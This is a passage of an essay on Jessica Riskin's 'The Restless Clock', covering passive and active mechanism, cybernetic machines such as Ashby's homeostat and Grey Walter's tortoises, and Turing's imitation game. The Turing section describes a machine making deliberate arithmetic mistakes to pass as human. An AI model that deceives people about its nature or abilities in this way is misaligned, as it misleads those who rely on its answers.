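# Jessica Riskin on cybernetics, Turing and early AI in "The Restless Clock"

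## Passive and active mechanism before the twentieth century

Jessica Riskin's *The Restless Clock* (2016) is a history of the idea that living things are machines. Riskin, a historian of science at Stanford University, starts with the mechanical saints and crowing roosters of medieval churches and finishes with cybernetics, robots and artificial intelligence. Her research took her to clockwork figures in the villages of the Swiss Jura and to Rodney Brooks's robot Cog at MIT, and she describes them in *Dilemmas of a Modern Machine-Man*, a working draft of the book's introduction.

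Nearly everyone in this history agrees that a living body is some kind of machine, but they disagree about what a machine is. In what Riskin calls passive or brute mechanism, a machine consists of inert parts that move only when something else moves them. In active mechanism, the machine's material is itself restless, purposeful or perceptive. Agency is then "a primitive feature of the natural world like force or matter", as the book puts it in a line quoted in PopMatters' review, *'The Restless Clock' Will Have You Pondering the Matter of Matter*. Passive mechanism won, but according to Robyn Arianrhod's 2016 review of *The Restless Clock*, Riskin aims to reopen possibilities that scientists closed off and to show that active mechanism shaped biology too.

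### Agency and Huxley's joke

Riskin defines agency as an intrinsic capacity to act in the world in a way that is "neither predetermined nor random". Agency is more basic than consciousness, because a thing must have agency to be conscious but can have agency without consciousness. One of Riskin's examples is a plant that seeks sunlight, which the historian of science Steven Shapin makes a sunflower in *More than Machines* (2016). The sunflower's turning starts within the plant, whereas a billiard ball struck by another ball is passive because its motion comes from outside.

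More strangely, Riskin also suggests that one might see agency in a compass needle swinging north, or in electrons moving so as to conserve charge. These cases seem to fit the idea of activity that begins inside a thing, but they fit the rest of the definition badly. A compass needle does the same thing every time, and physicists can predict it. Riskin's "agency" therefore covers two ideas, inner origin and freedom from predetermination, and a thing can have one without the other. Shapin remarks that she leaves the notion rough around the edges, "perhaps prudently, perhaps frustratingly".

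Riskin describes a rule of modern science that explanations must not attribute will or agency to natural phenomena. Under this rule, one cannot explain why the weight that drives a clock falls by saying that it wants to get closer to the centre of the earth. Biologists do say that proteins "regulate" and genes "dictate", but they treat this language as shorthand for a mechanical account that they have or expect to have.

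Riskin opens the book with a joke that depends on this rule. In 1868 the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave a lecture in Edinburgh on protoplasm, the material of living cells, which he called the physical basis of life. Huxley argued that its properties, including being alive, ought to follow from its components, with no added force called "vitality". Water has remarkable properties too, he said, and chemists do not suppose that something called "aquosity" takes possession of the hydrogen and oxygen and guides the particles to their places. Huxley meant his audience to laugh at aquosity and then notice that vitality is no better.

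The joke interests Riskin because it takes the ban on agency for granted and because its edge comes from people's uncertainty about whether the ban can extend to living things. Huxley conceded that nobody yet knew how water's properties followed from its composition, but he had "hope" and "faith" that scientists would one day deduce them, just as they could already deduce the workings of a watch from its parts. More than a century later, a biologist friend of Riskin's predicted to her that living phenomena would seem less purposeful the more biologists learned, then admitted under pressure that this was a matter of faith. The essayist George Scialabba (2016) retells their conversation in *The Difference It Makes*. Riskin takes the exchange as a sign that the ban is a commitment, and that a historian can ask where it came from.

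### From Descartes to Darwin

Her answer begins with René Descartes in the seventeenth century. On the older view, which went back to Aristotle, plants had a vegetative soul that made them grow, animals also had a sensitive soul, and human beings had both of these and a rational soul. Descartes kept only the rational soul and made it immaterial. He held that everything else, including animals and the human body, was matter, which moved only when other matter moved it.

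Descartes had lively machines in mind when he described animals as machines, and he did not intend to make animals seem dead. His models included the water-driven figures in the grottoes of French gardens, where a goddess might flee as a visitor stepped in. Riskin reads him as raising the status of machinery to explain life rather than explaining life away, and Shapin calls this reading superb. But Descartes attributed reason and will to an immaterial soul, and compared with that soul, the same warm and responsive animal-machine came to look rote and inert.

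The parts of an eye fit together as if for seeing. If matter has no purposes, something must explain the fit, and seventeenth-century writers such as John Ray and Robert Boyle credited it to a divine engineer. They also took the fit as proof that the engineer existed, which is known as the argument from design. William Paley gave its most famous version at the start of the nineteenth century. In his example, a walker who kicks a stone on a heath may suppose that it has always lain there, but a walker who finds a watch knows that it had a maker. In a 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Jessica Riskin pointed out that Paley's watch has to lie still, because if it yelped and scuttled away, the walker might well think it had got there by itself.

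Riskin argues that the idea of nature as a passive machine and the idea of a divine engineer depended on each other. A God who is the only source of purpose requires a world without purpose of its own, and such a world is hard to reconcile with living things unless a God supplies the purpose. Anyone who wanted a science free of the supernatural therefore had to locate purpose within nature.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the most thorough attempt, and the book takes its title from him. In German, the balance of a clock, the part that swings back and forth and regulates the rest, is called the *Unruhe*, which also means unrest or disquiet. Leibniz took this as a model of the human body, which is never perfectly at ease. He used the clock to show that a mechanism has tendencies of its own, whereas others used it to show that a mechanism depends on its maker. He also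 imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception, so Leibniz concluded that perception belonged to the substance of the machine.

Leibniz fits awkwardly into a history of naturalism, though, because he kept God as the organiser of the world and held that mechanism rests on immaterial "active force". After quoting Leibniz's statement that the principles of mechanism are metaphysical, Scialabba says he is inclined to pardon Voltaire for making fun of Leibniz.

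The French materialists of the eighteenth century fit Riskin's pattern better. Julien Offray de La Mettrie and Denis Diderot dropped the rational soul along with the others, and without a divine engineer they had to explain how the living machine came to exist. They began to imagine that it had made itself gradually, over many generations. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1744–1829) turned this idea into a systematic theory of evolution. He thought that living matter tended to grow more complex, a tendency he called the "power of life", and that animals slightly changed their bodies through their habits and passed the changes on. The textbook example is the giraffe that stretches for high leaves. Riskin thinks Lamarck's reputation for mysticism is backwards. In her view, he and his predecessors attributed creative power to organisms because they refused to appeal to a creator.

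Charles Darwin inherited both models. As a student he knew Paley nearly by heart, and natural selection explains the fitted parts that Paley had credited to God. Yet every edition of *On the Origin of Species* also includes what Darwin called the inherited effects of use and disuse, which is Lamarck's mechanism. Riskin sees Darwin as torn between the two. The German biologist August Weismann later cut the tails off mice for several generations and found that their offspring still grew normal tails. Riskin notes that neither Lamarck nor Darwin had said amputations were heritable, and that Weismann knew this. The neo-Darwinists who followed nonetheless rejected the inheritance of acquired characteristics altogether. In their theory organisms vary at random and the environment sorts them, so the organism is once again passive, shaped by outside forces. This is why Riskin told Carroll that the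 biologist Richard Dawkins, a well-known atheist, is Paley's heir.

Arianrhod doubts that passive mechanism ever depended on God as this story requires. Newton and others did use it to support their belief in a designer, but in her view physics worked because Newton restricted it to what people could measure and test. She adds that Newton's gravity looks as much like an inherent agency as anything in Leibniz, a point Riskin covers only in a brief endnote.

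The steps in Riskin's argument explain well why people before Darwin took the sides they did, but they are a weaker reason to think that passive mechanism is unstable today. Natural selection accounts for fitted parts through variation, inheritance and unequal survival, none of which involves a purpose. After Darwin, biologists no longer had to choose between an engineer outside nature and purposes within it. The neo-Darwinist organism does resemble Paley's watch in that outside forces shape it, but a theory can share the structure of a theological argument without needing its God.

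Reviewers have also questioned Riskin's religious history. She contrasts a Catholic world in which statues could be both mechanical and divine with a Protestant one that separated matter from spirit. Shapin replies that radical English Protestants such as the Diggers and Ranters believed that all matter was full of spirit, and that Boyle and Newton wrote of "active principles" in nature. Scialabba objects that Catholic theology always drew a sharp line between body and soul, whatever ordinary worshippers felt. These objections make it less clear who held which view, but they do not undermine the distinction between passive and active mechanism.

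### What difference does agency make?

Scialabba admires the book, but his main objection is to its idea of agency as an "intrinsic" capacity to act. After more than 500 pages, he writes, he still cannot tell a world with agency from a world without it. The word "intrinsic" is supposed to separate a squirrel from a rock, which cannot act unless something acts on it. Scialabba argues that nothing else can either, including a squirrel, because everything is part of a web of causes in which inside and outside are hard to tell apart. Without "intrinsic", agency is just the capacity to act, and the only evidence that a thing has this capacity is that it acts. In his view, that explains no more than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He concludes that Huxley perhaps had a point. He expects Riskin to answer that a commitment to agency at least generates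 new questions, but he asks where those questions are.

Shapin has a milder version of the worry. He says a watchmaker can build much the same watch whether or not she thinks its springs are sentient, and people treat their pets much the same whatever their philosophy. His own evidence about pets is mixed. Descartes was fond of his dog, Monsieur Grat, but Nicolas Malebranche, a priest and follower of Descartes, kicked a pregnant dog and assured his shocked companions that it felt nothing. Malebranche's theory did affect how he treated the dog, but it was a theory about feeling, which Riskin distinguishes from agency.

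Riskin's work on Lamarck offers the best answer to Scialabba, although treating it as an answer is an inference. In Deborah Kalb Books' *Q&A with Jessica Riskin* (2026), she recalls conceiving *The Power of Life* (2026), her biography of Lamarck, while finishing *The Restless Clock*, so the project did not begin as a reply to a review.

If Riskin is right about the eighteenth century, people who believed in self-making matter were the first to ask how species change, one of the most fruitful questions in biology. But people could have reached that question just by rejecting the idea of a divine engineer, whether or not they believed that matter strives.

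*The Power of Life* ends with "Lamarck was right". Riskin (2026) explains in *What Lamarck's Giraffe Got Right* that by this she means only that animals help shape the course of evolution by what they do. She gave Carroll several examples. Lizards in the Dominican Republic have spread from sea level up to the cold at 3,000 metres. They keep warm on sun-baked rocks, without having evolved a tolerance for cold, and dash into crevices when predators come. Over time they have evolved flat heads and short legs that suit a crevice. Among the Galápagos finches that Peter and Rosemary Grant studied for 40 years, populations stopped mating with each other long before they lost the ability to produce offspring together. In both cases, behaviour changed first and genetic change followed.

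Riskin has also raised questions in the plain sense that Scialabba asked for. In *Questions for Jablonka and Ginsburg Drawn from Lamarck's Life-Made World* (2023), she drew on Lamarck to ask Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg, who hold that living beings are beings that learn, how being alive, learning and evolutionary change are related. She also wondered whether anyone had looked in giraffes for epigenetic inheritance, the passing on of chemical changes around the DNA that affect how genes work. Finding no such study, she persuaded some biologists to start one, using cheek swabs from Namibia. They have found epigenetic differences between two giraffe species, and between giraffes and their short-necked relative the okapi. Riskin calls the work very preliminary. One would expect differences between species on almost any theory. To support Lamarck, the team would have to show that giraffes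 acquire such changes during life, pass them on, and end up with longer necks as a result.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne thinks that the sound part of this is already familiar to biologists. In *More misguided critique of the modern theory of evolution* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he criticises George Levine's *Was Lamarck Right About Evolution?* (2026), a favourable review of Riskin's *The Power of Life*, a book Coyne had not read. Levine quotes Riskin as saying that organisms are natural selection's "active conductors" as well as its objects. Coyne agrees that behaviour can redirect selection: beavers that build dams come under pressure for sharper teeth and better building. But he says that biologists already call this niche construction, and that it requires no intention or interest on the beaver's part. He also says that epigenetic changes caused by the environment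 vanish within a few generations and do not produce adaptations.

Riskin and Scialabba are closer on niche construction than they sound. Riskin cites it and credits her Stanford colleague Marcus Feldman, one of the biologists who developed it. She and Scialabba disagree about whether the word "agency" adds anything to it. The word does affect what biologists look for. A biologist who thinks of animals as agents will look for cases where behaviour changes first and genes follow, while one who thinks of them as vehicles for their genes may not. Thinking in terms of agency therefore raises some of the questions Scialabba asked for.

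It does not establish his two different worlds. A lizard's basking could follow entirely from its nerves and the air temperature and still steer the evolution of the lizard's skull. The examples support the modest half of Riskin's definition, that some causes of what a creature does, and of what its descendants become, lie in the creature. None of them tests the other half, that its actions are neither predetermined nor random.

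## Cybernetics: Wiener, Ashby and Grey Walter's tortoises

In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, writing with a physiologist and an engineer, argued in a philosophy journal that some machines have purposes. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, which Wiener named a few years later. Cybernetics is hard to place in Riskin's division between active and passive mechanism because its machines responded to their surroundings and sought goals, but their builders often explained them in terms of passive mechanism.

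### Purpose as negative feedback

The work began during the Second World War, when Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to calculate where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The historian of science Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Engineers had long used that principle in steam-engine governors and thermostats. Wiener and Bigelow, with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, extended it to animals and people.

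In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow consider only what goes into an object and what comes out, not what happens inside it. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches some definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if signals from the goal guide it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is not teleological, because it is over before signals from the frog's eye could correct it.

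One of their examples is a machine designed to hit a moving lamp. A light sensor measures how far the machine points away from the lamp, and the steering turns it to reduce that error. This is negative feedback, in which the signal from the goal counteracts the error instead of adding to it. If the machine points 20 degrees to the left of the lamp and each correction turns it through half the error, the error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. But if each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine swings to 30 degrees on the right, then 45 on the left, and misses.

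Rosenblueth and his co-authors recognised these growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. These patients have no obvious trouble at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The three men suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Scialabba asked what new questions a belief in agency could produce. In this case, a theory of purpose led to a claim about the brain that physiologists could test.

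Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not think that all machines have purposes. A clockmaker makes a clock for a purpose, but the clock's own movement has no final condition to reach. A torpedo that homes in on its target does, and they called such machines "intrinsically purposeful". Leibniz had found restlessness in the balance of a clock, but the cyberneticians used the clock as an example of a machine without a goal. Their classification also seems to exclude Riskin's compass needle from purposeful things, because the needle does not supply the energy for its own swing.

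Rosenblueth and colleagues were less clear about whether purpose belongs to the object or to the person watching it. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". Someone who decides to drink selects the goal and leaves the choice of muscles to the body. Later they narrowed teleology to behaviour controlled by the difference between an object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". The control is a fact about the object, but the word "interpreted" implies that an observer identifies the purpose.

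The narrower definition did answer an old objection to teleology, that it puts a cause after its effect. The torpedo steers by the signal reaching it now, and the future explosion does not affect its course, so teleology of this kind is compatible with determinism.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) applied the same thinking to the quarrel between mechanists, who held that living things were machines, and vitalists, who thought life needed something more. The French philosopher Henri Bergson had argued that physics and life have different kinds of time: a film of the planets still looks lawful when run backwards, but a living thing's history goes only one way. Wiener replied that modern automata receive messages from the world and act on them, so their time also goes only one way. He concluded that vitalism had won to the extent that even machines now had the time structure of life, but "this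 victory is a complete defeat", because the new machines were as mechanical as the old. He consigned the controversy to "the limbo of badly posed questions".

Wiener also chose Leibniz as the patron saint of cybernetics, because of his plans for a universal symbolism and a calculus of reasoning rather than his active mechanism. Leibniz's monads, the perceiving substances that he thought made up the world, appealed to Wiener less. He thought they resembled the figures that dance on top of a music box, because nothing outside could affect them, whereas the new automata interested him because the outside world affected them.

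### Ashby's homeostat

The target-seeking torpedo is limited as a model of life because its engineers must get the feedback right in advance. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that could find workable feedback for itself, and in 1947 he built one, which he called the homeostat. On 13 December 1948 the *Daily Herald* put it on the front page under the headline "The Clicking Brain Is Cleverer Than Man's", as Pickering recounts at the start of *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010).

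The historian Peter Asaro explains in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the machine is designed to keep certain "essential variables" within limits, much as a body must regulate its temperature. When one of them goes outside its limits, the machine randomly changes other things it controls until the essential variables are back within limits.

The homeostat had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot and a needle that could swing to either side of centre. The needle's position set the current that its unit sent to the others and back to itself, and the incoming currents turned the magnet. A push on one needle therefore moved all four, and the movements of the others affected the first in turn. Depending on how the connections were set, the needles either returned to the centre after a push or drove each other further and further from it.

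Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, each of which gave the connections a different strength and direction. Ashby took these values from a table of random numbers. When a needle went past its limit, the switch moved to the next position, and it kept moving until the needles settled. The four switches together had 390,625 (25⁴) combinations.

If Ashby reversed a connection, so that the current pushed a needle outwards instead of steadying it, the homeostat would click for a while and then settle into a new arrangement. He called this ability ultrastability. It works by feedback on two levels. The needles correct small disturbances, and the switches correct the connections when the needles fail.

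Ashby's own theory explains one limit of this method. In the Santiago Boys interview *Andy Pickering*, Pickering explains that Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states a system can be in. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls, so if none of the homeostat's 390,625 settings suits a disturbance, it will keep clicking through them. Random search is also slow. Ten such units would have about 95 trillion combinations, and trying them all at one a second would take three million years. Ashby's answer was to join the parts of a larger system loosely, so that each could settle separately and keep what it had found.

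Riskin treats a remark by Ashby as the epitome of the cybernetic view of mind. In *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head*, a 2023 essay for The New York Review of Books published seven years after the book, she quotes him as saying that "'real' intelligence does not exist. It is a myth." Ashby added that people get the idea of it as a child gets the idea of "real" magic from watching conjuring tricks. Riskin takes this as denying that minds exist, although beings with minds are everywhere in our experience.

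An argument in Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961) helps explain the remark. Ashby says that the most intelligent processes are those that seek goals, because they show a high power of "appropriate selection". In his view, people and computers both have this power, and neither can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. To go straight to one particular setting among the homeostat's 390,625, a machine would need about 18.6 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to 18 or 19 yes-or-no questions, and without that information it has to search.

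Ashby was therefore willing to call both people and machines intelligent. He denied that any further, "real" power produced right answers without information, just as a conjuror has no power beyond the trick. A collection of his aphorisms from the Cybernetics Society supports this narrower reading. In one he says "Intelligent is as intelligent does", and in another that people who still talk of "real" intelligence are hoping to find a meaning for the adjective later.

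This does not refute Riskin's complaint. If intelligence is only successful selection, Ashby's account has no place for anyone who understands what they are selecting. But he reached that account by asking what intelligence does, and his answer was that it selects.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, who studied brain waves at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, wanted a machine that explored. The homeostat sat on a bench and did nothing until it was disturbed, and Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs, makes itself comfortable and goes back to sleep.

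Walter, Ashby and Alan Turing all belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club for people interested in brains and machines. British cybernetics had begun independently of Wiener. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, quotes a letter Walter wrote after Wiener visited in 1947. Walter thought the Americans were working along the same lines as his late friend Kenneth Craik, "but with much less sparkle and humour".

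Walter built his first tortoises in the late 1940s from war-surplus parts and bits of old alarm clocks. Each had a shell, three wheels, two motors, two relays and two valves, the glass tubes that amplified signals before the transistor. Boden counts this as a nervous system of two neurones. One motor drove the front wheel and the other steered it. The photocell turned with the steering, so it always pointed the way the wheel was heading. The valves amplified its signal, and the relays switched the motors according to how strong the signal was:

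| Light reaching the photocell | Drive motor | Steering motor | What the tortoise did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed | Moved in loops while the photocell swept the room |
| Moderate | Full speed | Off | Headed for the light |
| Bright | Full speed | Half speed | Veered away |

A tortoise therefore approached a lamp, turned aside when it got too close, and came round again. Walter used this behavior to bring the tortoise back to recharge, without building in a rule about returning when the battery was low. He put a bright lamp in a hutch with a battery charger. With a fresh battery, the tortoise came near the hutch and veered off. As the battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive, so the bright lamp had the same effect as a moderate one and the tortoise drove straight in.

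The shell worked as a touch sensor. When it hit something, it closed a switch that turned the amplifier into an oscillator. The motors then alternated between two states and light no longer had any effect, so the tortoise pushed and turned until it was clear of the obstacle.

Walter made large claims for these circuits. He hoped to build a model with, among other things, curiosity, foresight, memory and "free-will in the sense of unpredictability". His example of free will was a tortoise between two equally attractive lamps. The tortoise avoids the dilemma of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two identical bundles of hay, by going to whichever lamp its turning photocell meets first. The direction the photocell faces at the start fully determines this choice, so onlookers find it unpredictable only because they don't know that direction.

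Each tortoise carried a small lamp on its head, which went out whenever the photocell received enough light. In front of a mirror, the tortoise detected the reflection of its own lamp and moved towards it. The lamp then went out, the reflection vanished, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. Walter described the machine as "flickering, twittering and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". He made his boldest claim about this behaviour in *Scientific American* in 1950, writing that if an animal behaved this way, people might accept it as evidence of some degree of self-awareness.

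The circuit doesn't support that conclusion, because it can't distinguish the tortoise's own light from any other. An ordinary lamp wired to go out whenever the tortoise faced it should produce the same jig as the mirror, although the tortoise would no longer be looking at itself. Two tortoises also danced with each other, bumping and backing away, because each carried a light. Walter's argument is better as a warning about animal experiments, since it shows how little machinery can produce behaviour that an observer would take for self-recognition.

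In 1950 Walter built an additional circuit, called CORA, that enabled a tortoise to learn. He based it on the conditioned reflexes that Ivan Pavlov had studied in dogs. After a whistle had sounded repeatedly just before a flash of light, CORA produced the response to light at the whistle alone, though like Pavlov's dogs it needed occasional reinforcement. A tortoise connected to CORA could learn to come when someone whistled, or to back off if the whistle had often come just before a collision.

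The public loved the tortoises. One called Elsie appeared at the Festival of Britain in 1951, and later amused a scientific meeting by pursuing women's legs, presumably because nylon stockings reflected the light. According to Boden, most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys for nearly thirty years because of the publicity, the primitive electronics and Walter's failure to set out the theory at length. Their reputation recovered with the behaviour-based robots of the 1980s.

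### Riskin's reading and Pickering's

By the standards of *The Restless Clock*, these machines are active in many ways. A tortoise is restless and purposeful, and even the homeostat has a precedent in the book. In a passage that Shapin quotes, Riskin says that liquids offered Descartes "a material basis for agency" because they "pursue equilibria" and climb siphons. The homeostat also pursued an equilibrium, and changed its own connections to reach it.

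Riskin nonetheless places cybernetics on the passive side. She states this most clearly in the New York Review of Books essay, where she groups it with behaviourist psychology and neo-Darwinism as fields "denying the real existence of mind". On this view, what looks like intelligence or purpose from outside reduces to parts that have neither, an assumption she calls the emptiness axiom. Her evidence for cybernetics is Ashby's remark, though the phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 paper would support her equally well. The machines can therefore be active in their behaviour even though their makers described them in passive terms.

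Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* is much warmer. He thinks the British cyberneticians saw the brain as an organ for acting in the world, and only secondarily for thinking about it. Ashby had written in 1948 that for a biologist "the brain is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine". Pickering calls this view "performative" and contrasts it with the later picture of the brain as a processor of symbols. He treats the homeostat as "ontological theater", a small staged version of what the world is like. Its units act on and react to one another, none has a plan of the whole, and the outcome emerges from their interaction. He told The Santiago Boys that people, too, must get along with systems whose inner workings they do not know, by acting on them and seeing how they respond.

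Riskin and Pickering agree about the circuits, so more facts about them will not fully resolve their disagreement. Such facts could still show whether a particular purpose belongs to the machine or is only attributed to it by an observer. The tortoise changes course when the lamp is moved, and the homeostat finds a new setting when a connection is reversed, whether or not anyone is watching. Goal-seeking is therefore a property of the machine in a way that the self-awareness attributed to the tortoise in front of a mirror is not, and on this point the evidence favours Pickering.

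The origin of the machines' goals supports Riskin's argument. Ashby chose the limits for the homeostat's needles, and Walter chose the level at which a light became too bright for the tortoise. The machines found their own ways to reach goals their builders had set, which puts an engineer outside the mechanism, as in the argument from design. A machine that came to regulate a variable its builder hadn't specified would be better evidence for active mechanism, but neither the homeostat nor the tortoise did that.

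The other half of Riskin's definition, that an agent's acts are neither predetermined nor random, is harder to test. The homeostat combines the two things her definition excludes, since it follows fixed rules until a needle crosses its limit and then moves to settings taken from a random-number table. This might be harder to see in a more complicated machine, but Scialabba's objection would still apply.

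The evidence for what the cyberneticians believed is in their papers and letters, which support several answers. Riskin's reading fits what Ashby said about intelligence better than it fits Walter's ambitions, and Pickering's fits both men's machines better than it fits Ashby's remark. Notebooks recording how the builders reacted when a machine did something unexpected would be useful, particularly if they show whether the builders looked for a fault or began to study the new behaviour.

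## Turing's imitation game and learning machine

Alan Turing belonged to the same dining club as Ashby and Walter, but he imagined a machine that could talk about poetry. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. In a 2023 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Riskin argues that Turing gave his imaginary machine a personality and then denied that anything really has one.

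### The imitation game

In the first version of Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which gives the familiar version where the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human being.

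Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for a billion binary digits, or about 125 megabytes, would play this game well. He wrote that after five minutes of questioning, "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the machine correctly. A machine could meet this standard even if interrogators identified it in 70 percent of games, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Turing offered the figure as a forecast, but people have since used it as a pass mark.

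He illustrated the game with a few invented questions and answers. The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh, and the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the witness gives 105,621, which is 100 too low, as a person would get by forgetting to carry a one. The interrogator then poses a chess problem in which the interrogator has only a king and the witness has a king and a rook. The witness thinks for 15 seconds and gives checkmate by moving the rook to the far end of the board.

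At least one of these answers is a tactic. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The refusal to write a sonnet could be a tactic too.

In a second dialogue, Turing answers the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing imagines giving a sonnet-writing machine the kind of oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote. The machine's sonnet begins with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine says that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared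 to one. The examiner then gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick, from Dickens's novel, reminds it of Christmas "in a way", and argues that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

Riskin finds in these answers a modest and likeable character who can't write poetry, is bad at sums and plays along with whimsical questions. But the dialogues have two different witnesses, one who never could write poetry and one who has just written a sonnet. She also wonders why Turing's first thought was a sonnet about a bridge. Jefferson's lecture probably explains the sonnet, if not the bridge, and much of the whimsy makes sense as teasing. Bernardo Gonçalves, a researcher at the University of São Paulo, argues in his doctoral thesis (Gonçalves, 2020) that the game came out of a controversy with Jefferson and two other scientists,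 Douglas Hartree and Michael Polanyi.

### Teaching a machine

Turing calculated that about sixty people could write the necessary program by hand in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He thought it would be quicker to build a simple machine and teach it. His ideas about teaching come from two texts that describe somewhat different machines, but Riskin's essay presents the teaching as a single process.

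*Intelligent Machinery*, a report Turing wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, describes "unorganised machines", which start out largely random. Some are networks of simple units resembling neurons. Another has a table that lists what to do in each situation, with many entries blank. When this machine reaches a blank, it fills it in at random and acts on the result. A teacher can then send a "pleasure" signal, which makes the new entries permanent, or a "pain" signal, which erases them. If the machine should print a 1 in some situation but prints a 0, a pain signal erases the entry, and the machine chooses again next time. When it happens to print a 1, a pleasure signal makes that response permanent.

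In the 1948 report, Turing also explained why an intelligent machine should be fallible. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent system of logic strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. This and related results imply that a machine that judges mathematical statements and never gives a wrong answer will sometimes give no answer. Some people thought this proved that machines could not match human minds. Turing replied that people make mistakes, so nobody should require a machine to be infallible.

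In the same report, Turing divided intelligence into discipline and initiative. Discipline is the ability to carry out instructions, and he proposed to study initiative as the ability to search. An "intellectual" search is one for a combination with some desired property, as in solving a puzzle. In an "evolutionary" search, organisms survive if they happen to have a good combination of genes. A "cultural" search is the work of the human community as a whole.

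The 1950 paper replaces the unorganised machine with a "child machine", which Turing compared to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank pages. A reward makes the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment makes them less likely. Turing noted that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine", so Riskin is too literal when she describes the machine as "given to pleasure and pain". Turing had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but didn't consider the experiment a real success.

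Rewards and punishments are also a slow way to teach, because each one conveys only a yes or a no. Teaching a 30-letter line of verse would take about 140 of them, at 4.7 bits a letter. Turing remarked that a child who learned a whole poem this way, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. His child machine would therefore also take instructions in a symbolic language. If it had stored as facts that the teacher had told it to do its homework and that everything the teacher said was true, it would start its homework.

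Turing also recommended including a random element. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can start at 51 and count upwards, or pick numbers at random. Counting is much better here, since it reaches the only solution, 81, on the 31st try, while random picks would need about 150 tries on average. But Turing thought a great many behaviours would satisfy a teacher, and that an orderly search might first have to get through a huge region containing none of them.

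Turing compared this kind of teaching to evolution, likening changes in the machine to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. In the terms of *The Restless Clock*, this makes the child machine passive, like the neo-Darwinist organism, because it varies and something outside it selects. Yet Turing also wrote that intelligent behaviour presumably departs slightly from "completely disciplined behaviour" without becoming random. This is very close to Riskin's definition of agency as neither predetermined nor random.

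Riskin objects that the machine searches only by fixed rules, by chance, or by a mix of the two, and never reflectively, as a person does when looking for the right word. Turing expected the machine to revise its own methods by observing their results, but the rules for revising them would stay fixed. If agency requires something beyond rules and chance, the child machine lacks agency, as the homeostat did.

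### The BBC discussion of 1952

In January 1952, the BBC twice broadcast a discussion called *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* The speakers were Turing, Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman, who had taught Turing. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. About 100,000 people listened. The four men read from prepared remarks, which they had all altered beforehand.

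Turing changed the game for the occasion so that a jury of people who were not experts on machines would question one hidden witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. A machine would pass if it deceived a "considerable proportion" of the jury. When Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing said it would be at least 100 years.

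Braithwaite said that it is easy to build a machine that adjusts itself to one feature of its surroundings, but that people and animals can adjust to almost any feature. They adjust to whatever they are attending to, and they attend to what interests them. Their interests come from their appetites, drives and instincts, which he called "springs of action". A machine without these springs might be unable to learn from experience in general.

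According to Riskin, Turing replied that a machine without appetites could try out combinations at random and receive corrections. Turing did say something like this, but to Newman, who had asked how a machine could invent a concept its programmer didn't have. Turing suggested it could combine words more or less at random and give the results marks for merit. It might begin by grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet as "precipitation". He admitted the method would be "shockingly slow".

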